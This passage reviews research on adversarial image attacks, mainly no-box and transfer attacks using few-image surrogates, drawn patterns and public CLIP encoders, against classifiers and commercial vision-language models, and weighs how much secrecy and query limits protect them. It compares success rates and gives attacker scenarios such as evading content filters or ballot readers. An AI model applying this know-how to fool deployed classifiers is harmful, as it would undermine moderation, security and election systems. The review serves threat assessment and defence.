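Swin-L is a large transformer trained with a combination of adversarial training, extensive pre-training and data augmentation. An attacker with its weights could still fool it on about a quarter of the images, but an attacker relying on transfer alone almost never could. Keeping the weights secret and restricting queries therefore still protects a defended model considerably at this budget, although Li and colleagues had argued that such precautions were no longer adequate.

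Universal perturbations, the type of attack closest to the drawn patterns, did worst, succeeding on 1.02% of images against the defended ResNet-50 and 0.21% against Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues computed these perturbations from a surrogate, so the drawn circles could do better or worse. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the feature-denoising group, the circles slightly outperformed the best transfer attack, so poor results for transfer attacks don't rule out better results for drawn patterns.

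As in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, a robust surrogate helped only against robust victims. Using one raised the success rate of GHOST, an attack that makes random variations of a single network, from 0.53% to 8.16% against a robust Swin-L, but lowered it from 49.36% to 17.95% against an ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker therefore has to guess whether the victim is defended when choosing a surrogate.

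Some defences are also weaker against transfer attacks than their ranking suggests. The second-ranked model in the test combined a robust network with an ordinary one, and several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older defended models. Djilani and colleagues suspect its ordinary component was too similar to the attackers' surrogates. An attacker with only a few images might be able to exploit the same weakness, but none of these studies tested this.

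### Large encoders and vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and can answer questions about the images. Many use a large pre-trained encoder to convert the image into numbers for the language model. A short search found no published test of few-image surrogates or drawn patterns against these models or their encoders. In *MF-CLIP*, Zhang and colleagues described no-box attacks as relatively underexplored, but their own attack uses the pre-trained model CLIP as its surrogate.

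The image encoders are vulnerable to attackers with more resources. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents universal perturbations that transfer across CLIP models, data and tasks, and improves transfer by using more surrogate models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that the visual parts of large vision-language models remain vulnerable, and describes earlier attacks that combine several surrogates. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the attacker computes gradients through the vision encoder alone, which takes much less memory and time than using the whole model. All three approaches require a trained model, and none shows what an attacker could do with only twenty photographs or a drawing.

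A test on DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, is the closest that few-image research comes to a general-purpose encoder. Malik and colleagues used DINO to track objects in video and measured the Jaccard index, the overlap between predicted and correct regions. Their attacks reduced the index from 61.8 to between 46.6 and 51.65, depending on the surrogate. However, the surrogates were trained on 40,000 to 79,000 images, and DINO dates from 2021.

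Results on older classifiers are a poor guide to how well these attacks work on current systems. Even the four small transformers differed by almost 35 points under the same attack, and large encoders differ from them in size, training data and training task. The tests on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision are also several years old, and the companies may have changed their models since.

An attack's success is harder to measure when the model answers in words. An ImageNet classifier that labels a fish "shower curtain" is plainly wrong, but a vision-language model could answer "a fish behind a pattern of circles", which describes the added pattern and still identifies the fish. A fair test would have to separate such answers from real mistakes and compare the error rate with the model's error rate on the unaltered photographs.

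## What is the least a realistic attacker needs to know?

How much an attacker needs to know depends on its goal and on the classifier it attacks. To make an ordinary ImageNet classifier give any wrong label, it needs only the photograph it will alter. A drawn pattern of circles fools most undefended classifiers at a budget of 16/255. But the pattern can't make a classifier give a chosen label, and it raises the error rate of a well-defended model by only five or six percentage points.

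### What each kind of access costs and gains

Published results show how much a resource helps an attacker only when the same test includes attacks with and without it. The table below lists such comparisons, roughly in order of increasing access.

Two of the table's rows involve queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used the public image encoder CLIP to find a starting point for Sign Flip Attack, a query method for attackers who see only the victim's label. Suya and colleagues gave the attacker four fully trained models and the victim's scores for every class. They tried transfer first and ran Square Attack only on the images where transfer had failed.

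| What the attacker has | What it costs | Result and comparison from the same test |
|---|---|---|
| The image to be altered | One drawing and a blur | Circles fooled nine classifiers on 88.79% of images; the best transfer attack from a ResNet-152 reached 88.84% |
| 20 unlabelled images | Up to 15,000 training iterations | Victim accuracy fell from 87.14% to 39.14% |
| 20 labelled images from two classes | The same number of iterations, plus labelling | Victim accuracy fell to 35.94% |
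| 79,000 unlabelled paintings | 50 passes through the collection | Victim accuracy fell to 30.48% |
| A model trained on the victim's data | A download, if anyone has published one | Victim accuracy fell to 37.00% with a basic attack |
| A public encoder and the victim's labels | A download and 2,350 queries on average | The attack took 10,522 queries without the encoder |
| Four fully trained models and the victim's scores | Four downloads and 117 queries on average | Square Attack took 2,317 queries without the models |
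| The victim's weights | A leak or a break-in | 43.84% success on a defended ResNet-50; queries gave 16.05% and transfer 2.92% |

All the victim accuracies come from the same 5,000 photographs and seven victim models, at a perturbation budget of 0.08. Malik and colleagues trained the auto-encoders in those rows, and Li and colleagues ran the attack from the fully trained model.

An attack using twenty unlabelled photographs gains 48 points over not attacking at all. Nobody has tested a drawing on the same photographs, so the photographs' own contribution is unknown. Further resources add much less. Labels add 3.20 points, and the surrogate trained on paintings is 5.46 points stronger than the one trained on labelled photographs. The fully trained model scores below both surrogates, probably only because Li and colleagues used a basic attack on it.

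### The cost of a surrogate for every twenty images

Li and colleagues' method trains a separate auto-encoder for each small set of images, using up to 15,000 iterations. This works out to at most 750 iterations per photograph with sets of twenty and 7,500 with sets of two. Someone who wants to alter a single photograph needs up to 15,000 iterations for it.

Li and colleagues ran their experiments on one Tesla V100 graphics processor but gave no running times. If an iteration took 0.05 seconds (an invented figure), one auto-encoder would take 12.5 minutes to train. The 250 needed for all 5,000 test photographs would take about 52 hours, and the 2,500 needed with sets of two would take about 22 days. The training time would hardly matter to someone with a single target, but it would to someone altering thousands of images a day.

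For attacks on that scale, training on a large collection takes less computation. In fifty passes through 79,000 paintings, the network processes an image 3.95 million times. If each iteration of the few-image method handled one image, the same amount of training would produce about 263 small auto-encoders, enough for some 5,300 photographs. The auto-encoder trained on paintings works on any number of further photographs without more training.

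Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time rather than number of steps, because an attacker cares about succeeding in the time available. In their targeted tests, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer, and it still finished sooner than 40 steps of a slower method. Li and colleagues' comparison looks less fair by this standard. They used 300 attack steps on both surrogates, but the auto-encoder also needed up to 15,000 training iterations. An attacker with a downloaded model could have used that training time to run a stronger attack.

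Collecting the images also takes human effort. An attacker with one target has to find nineteen other photographs, whereas in the ImageNet experiment every photograph in a set was used both for training and as a target.

### What "twenty images" leaves out

The number of images is only one of the conditions behind the few-image results. Later work has relaxed some of the others:

| Condition in Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests | What is known without it |
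|---|---|
| The training set includes the image under attack | Surrogates trained on tens of thousands of other images work, but no test used only twenty |
| The best version needs labels and a second class | Malik and colleagues' label-free attacks come close on convolutional networks, less so on transformers |
| The budget is 0.08 or 0.1 | At 0.03, victims lose as little as 11.4% of the images they had classified correctly |
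| Any wrong label counts as success | Neither Li and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues report success rates for a chosen label |

The twenty images also matched the victims' training data unusually well, because they came from ImageNet's validation set. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* criticises similar hidden advantages in tests of transfer attacks. An attacker's own phone photographs of goldfish would match less well, although the success with paintings suggests that this might not matter much.

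The attacker also needs control over the exact pixels that reach the classifier. In the face tests, Li and colleagues aligned each face and resized it to 112 by 112 pixels before adding the perturbation. A real system may crop and resize the photograph after the attacker submits it, which could weaken a fine pattern. Printing the image makes the attack harder still. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 20,000 adversarial examples and found an even larger gap between digital and physical results for black-box attacks than for white-box ones.

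A no-box attacker also gets no feedback before the real attempt. Whether that matters depends on how many attempts it can make. Suppose an attack works on 11.4% of images, the minimum at a budget of 0.03, and that each image succeeds or fails independently. Someone who uploads six different banned pictures then has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.114)⁶ ≈ 0.52

of getting at least one past the classifier. This person doesn't need to know which picture got through. Someone who has to pass one face check has a single chance of 11.4%. An attack that looks weak in a table of averages may therefore be useful to a spammer and nearly useless to an impostor.

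### Public encoders

The few-image setting excludes any model pre-trained on comparable data. An attacker targeting a classifier of ordinary photographs has no reason to accept that restriction, because they can download CLIP, DINOv2 and other image encoders for free and use them without training images, labels or queries.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates to attack commercial vision-language models. The attacker chooses a target image and adjusts the original, within the pixel budget, until the encoders produce similar features for both. If the victim model processes images in a similar way, it should describe the target instead of the original. The claimed success rates, given in the paper's full title, are above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

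Later tests with stricter criteria give much lower rates. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) measures success by similarity to the target, with a threshold of 0.8 in one test. M-Attack then succeeded on about a fifth of images against GPT-4o and about one in fifty against the newer GPT-5.4. The paper's own method, PRAF-Attack, adds DINOv2 and a small vision-language model to the CLIP surrogates. It succeeded on just over half of the images against GPT-4o, and on between a sixth and a third against GPT-5.4 and recent versions of Gemini and Claude. With the threshold at 0.9, M-Attack succeeded on fewer than 7% of images against each of the six commercial models.

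*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also found that success falls as the criterion gets stricter. It notes that an answer can match the target in meaning and still contain details of the original image, so a high similarity score doesn't mean that the victim mistook one picture for the other. The attacker computes the whole perturbation on public CLIP models before sending the image to the victim, so the attack needs no more access than a no-box attack, apart from the CLIP encoders.

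*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used the same 1,000 pairs of images against 15 victim models, again with three CLIP models as surrogates. The success rates are hard to compare with those of the auto-encoders, because these attacks are targeted and the victim models output text. But these attacks have a realistic chance of getting a chosen answer from a recent commercial system, and few-image studies have reported nothing similar.

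How well CLIP works as a surrogate probably depends on the victim's encoder. In a preliminary test, *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports success rates of about 82% on a CLIP encoder, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, the last two being from other encoder families. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can partly make up for it by combining surrogates. In the same paper, two open vision-language models, both free to download, achieved 13% and 16% separately against GPT-4o and 41% together.

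### Where an attacker may have no comparable model

Suya and colleagues warn that good public models exist mainly for images, and that attackers may not find them in other domains, especially security-critical ones. Attackers may also lack good public models for some image classifiers, such as those that read data from a proprietary sensor, inspect industrial parts or work with restricted medical scans.

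Few-image attacks would be most useful where no comparable model is public but the attacker can obtain a handful of images. A patient might have several of their own scans, but they would also need scans with a different diagnosis for the labelled version of the attack, and a way to alter the digital file before the classifier received it. Anyone who could alter files in a hospital's archive could probably copy many more than twenty scans from it.

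In industrial inspection, a supplier who wants faulty parts to pass can photograph as many good ones as it likes, but it would have few images of faulty parts and few taken with the inspector's own camera and lighting. If the inspector uses a proprietary sensor, the only available images might be a few in a brochure or a scientific article. This case may be the closest match to the setting Li and colleagues describe.

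Li et al., Malik et al. and Sun et al. did not attack any of these kinds of classifier. Malik et al. list medical scans among their sources of training images, but the models they attack work with everyday photographs and video. Attacking a specialised classifier would test the few-image idea much better than another attack on ImageNet.

Such a test would also have to include a public encoder trained on photographs, since an attacker without a comparable model could still use one. X-rays and photographs both contain edges and textures, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that early layers trained on one dataset can be useful against victims trained on another. A surrogate trained on twenty images from the right domain would have to do better than both this encoder and a drawing. A drawing might be easier to spot on a scan with large smooth areas.

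Acharya and colleagues' election study comes closest to a specialised system, although their attacker has far more access. The target models classify small greyscale images of ballot bubbles as blank or filled. The attacker can query the classifier, holds some of the ballot data and controls a compromised printer. The attacker uses the printer to add a faint perturbation to the blank bubble beside their preferred candidate, so that the classifier counts it as filled. If the voter has chosen the rival, the ballot appears to contain two votes, and officials may discard it. The scenario concerns future elections, since US elections have not fully integrated machine learning.

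In the transfer attacks, the attacker trains a surrogate on ballot images labelled by the victim. In the digital tests, this attack never fooled the transformer CaiT at a budget of 16/255, while three query attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50% at the same budget. Training a surrogate on the right kind of images evidently doesn't guarantee success, even with the victim's own labels. The CaiT result may not hold for other pairs of models, since Acharya and colleagues also found that perturbations made on one ballot classifier could fool another.

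They did not try training an auto-encoder on ten blank and ten filled bubbles. This would be easy with their data, and the victim classifiers already distinguish exactly two classes.

### Would attackers bother with a surrogate?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, doubt that attackers need such methods. They searched the public AI Incident Database and found no reported incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had classified with low confidence in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training set. A small sample of the rest used tricks that attackers have known for decades.

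A competition to get past a phishing detector showed the importance of human effort. The winners needed only 320 queries but were the last to submit their solution. The team in third place used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack by the number of queries it needs. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

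This evidence can miss successful attacks. The phishing data covered only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would exclude an adversarial page that the detector confidently accepted. An incident database includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their claim.

Work in other areas of security gives some support to the idea that attackers prefer simple methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither access the model's gradients nor query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that blind perturbations, which need no knowledge of the model, are the most practical attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not use gradients, but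 assumes they could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. That search needs feedback, which a no-box attacker doesn't have.

In image classification, the equivalent of a blind perturbation is a drawn pattern. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right about attackers' preferences, attackers are unlikely to use the auto-encoder when a drawn pattern would also work.

Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat. An attacker needs only one attempt against the victim, so rate limits don't help, and no access to the victim's weights. But they assume the attacker can train surrogates on the victim's data, which they say usually comes from public sources. Suya and colleagues think a complete mismatch between the attacker's data and the victim's is closest to the situation with commercial systems, because companies often keep their training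 data private.

Suya and colleagues suggest that the most relevant attacker in practice may have many images roughly similar to the victim's data, since these are easy to find online. They found no published attack designed for this case, although Malik and colleagues' experiment with 79,000 paintings appears to fit. The few-image setting instead assumes an attacker with very few images that closely match the victim's data. Such an attacker could have a few faces photographed under the same conditions as the victim's training images, for example, but this is probably less common.

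The classifier is also rarely the whole system. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, while companies use them as parts of larger pipelines. Apruzzese and colleagues give Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its first layers block attacks on a large scale, including those that rely on many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system doesn't respond immediately, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from its decisions. A perturbation that fools an image classifier might still fail against the other layers of a pipeline.

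### What secrecy and query limits can still do

Li and colleagues concluded that secrecy and query limits no longer protect a classifier. The drawn patterns support that conclusion even better than the auto-encoders do when the classifier is ordinary and the attacker is satisfied with any mistake, because the patterns need no training images. The owner of such a classifier has little reason to expect that hiding the weights will keep it safe.

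The weights of a defended model are still worth hiding, given the gap at 4/255 in the last row of the first table. A company that builds its product on a public encoder loses some of this protection, because anyone can download the encoder and compute gradients on it. Choosing a less common encoder might help a little, judging by the lower success rates on SigLIP and InternViT, but an attacker could add those encoders to their surrogates.

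Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that needed at least four million queries on CIFAR-10 to extract information from a model, far more than most services would allow. Showing attackers less of the model's output also helps. In targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, attackers who saw every score almost always succeeded, while the best label-only method succeeded on about 20% of images.

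A public encoder weakens both measures. In the label-only test from the table, half of the attacks that started from CLIP succeeded within 12 queries. A query limit low enough to stop them would also stop many ordinary users, and no limit can stop an attack that works on the first attempt.

A defender can also hide whether its model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose a defended or an undefended model. Attackers do better when their choice matches the defender's, so secrecy can help the defender. How much it helps depends on how much worse the attacker does after a wrong guess. On ImageNet, attackers did about 25.05 percentage points worse when they used a defended surrogate against undefended victims, and about 1.71 points worse when they used an undefended surrogate against defended victims.

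Let q be the probability that the victim is defended. The defended surrogate is the better choice only if

1.71q > 25.05(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 25.05/26.76, or about 0.94. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim should therefore use an undefended surrogate, and will lose fewer than two points if the victim turns out to be defended. These are averages over many attacks and models, so the secret can be worth more in particular cases. Fenaux and colleagues report that tests using only undefended surrogates can underestimate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

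Adversarial training protects a classifier against attackers with limited access better than keeping any of these secrets does. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES and TREMBA, two attacks that combine surrogates with queries. The attacks succeeded on 81.08% and 89.56% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 2.83% and 3.56% against an adversarially trained one. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be worthwhile even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A developer can start by testing a classifier with circles, stripes and checkerboards at several perturbation budgets, which takes no surrogate and very little computing time.
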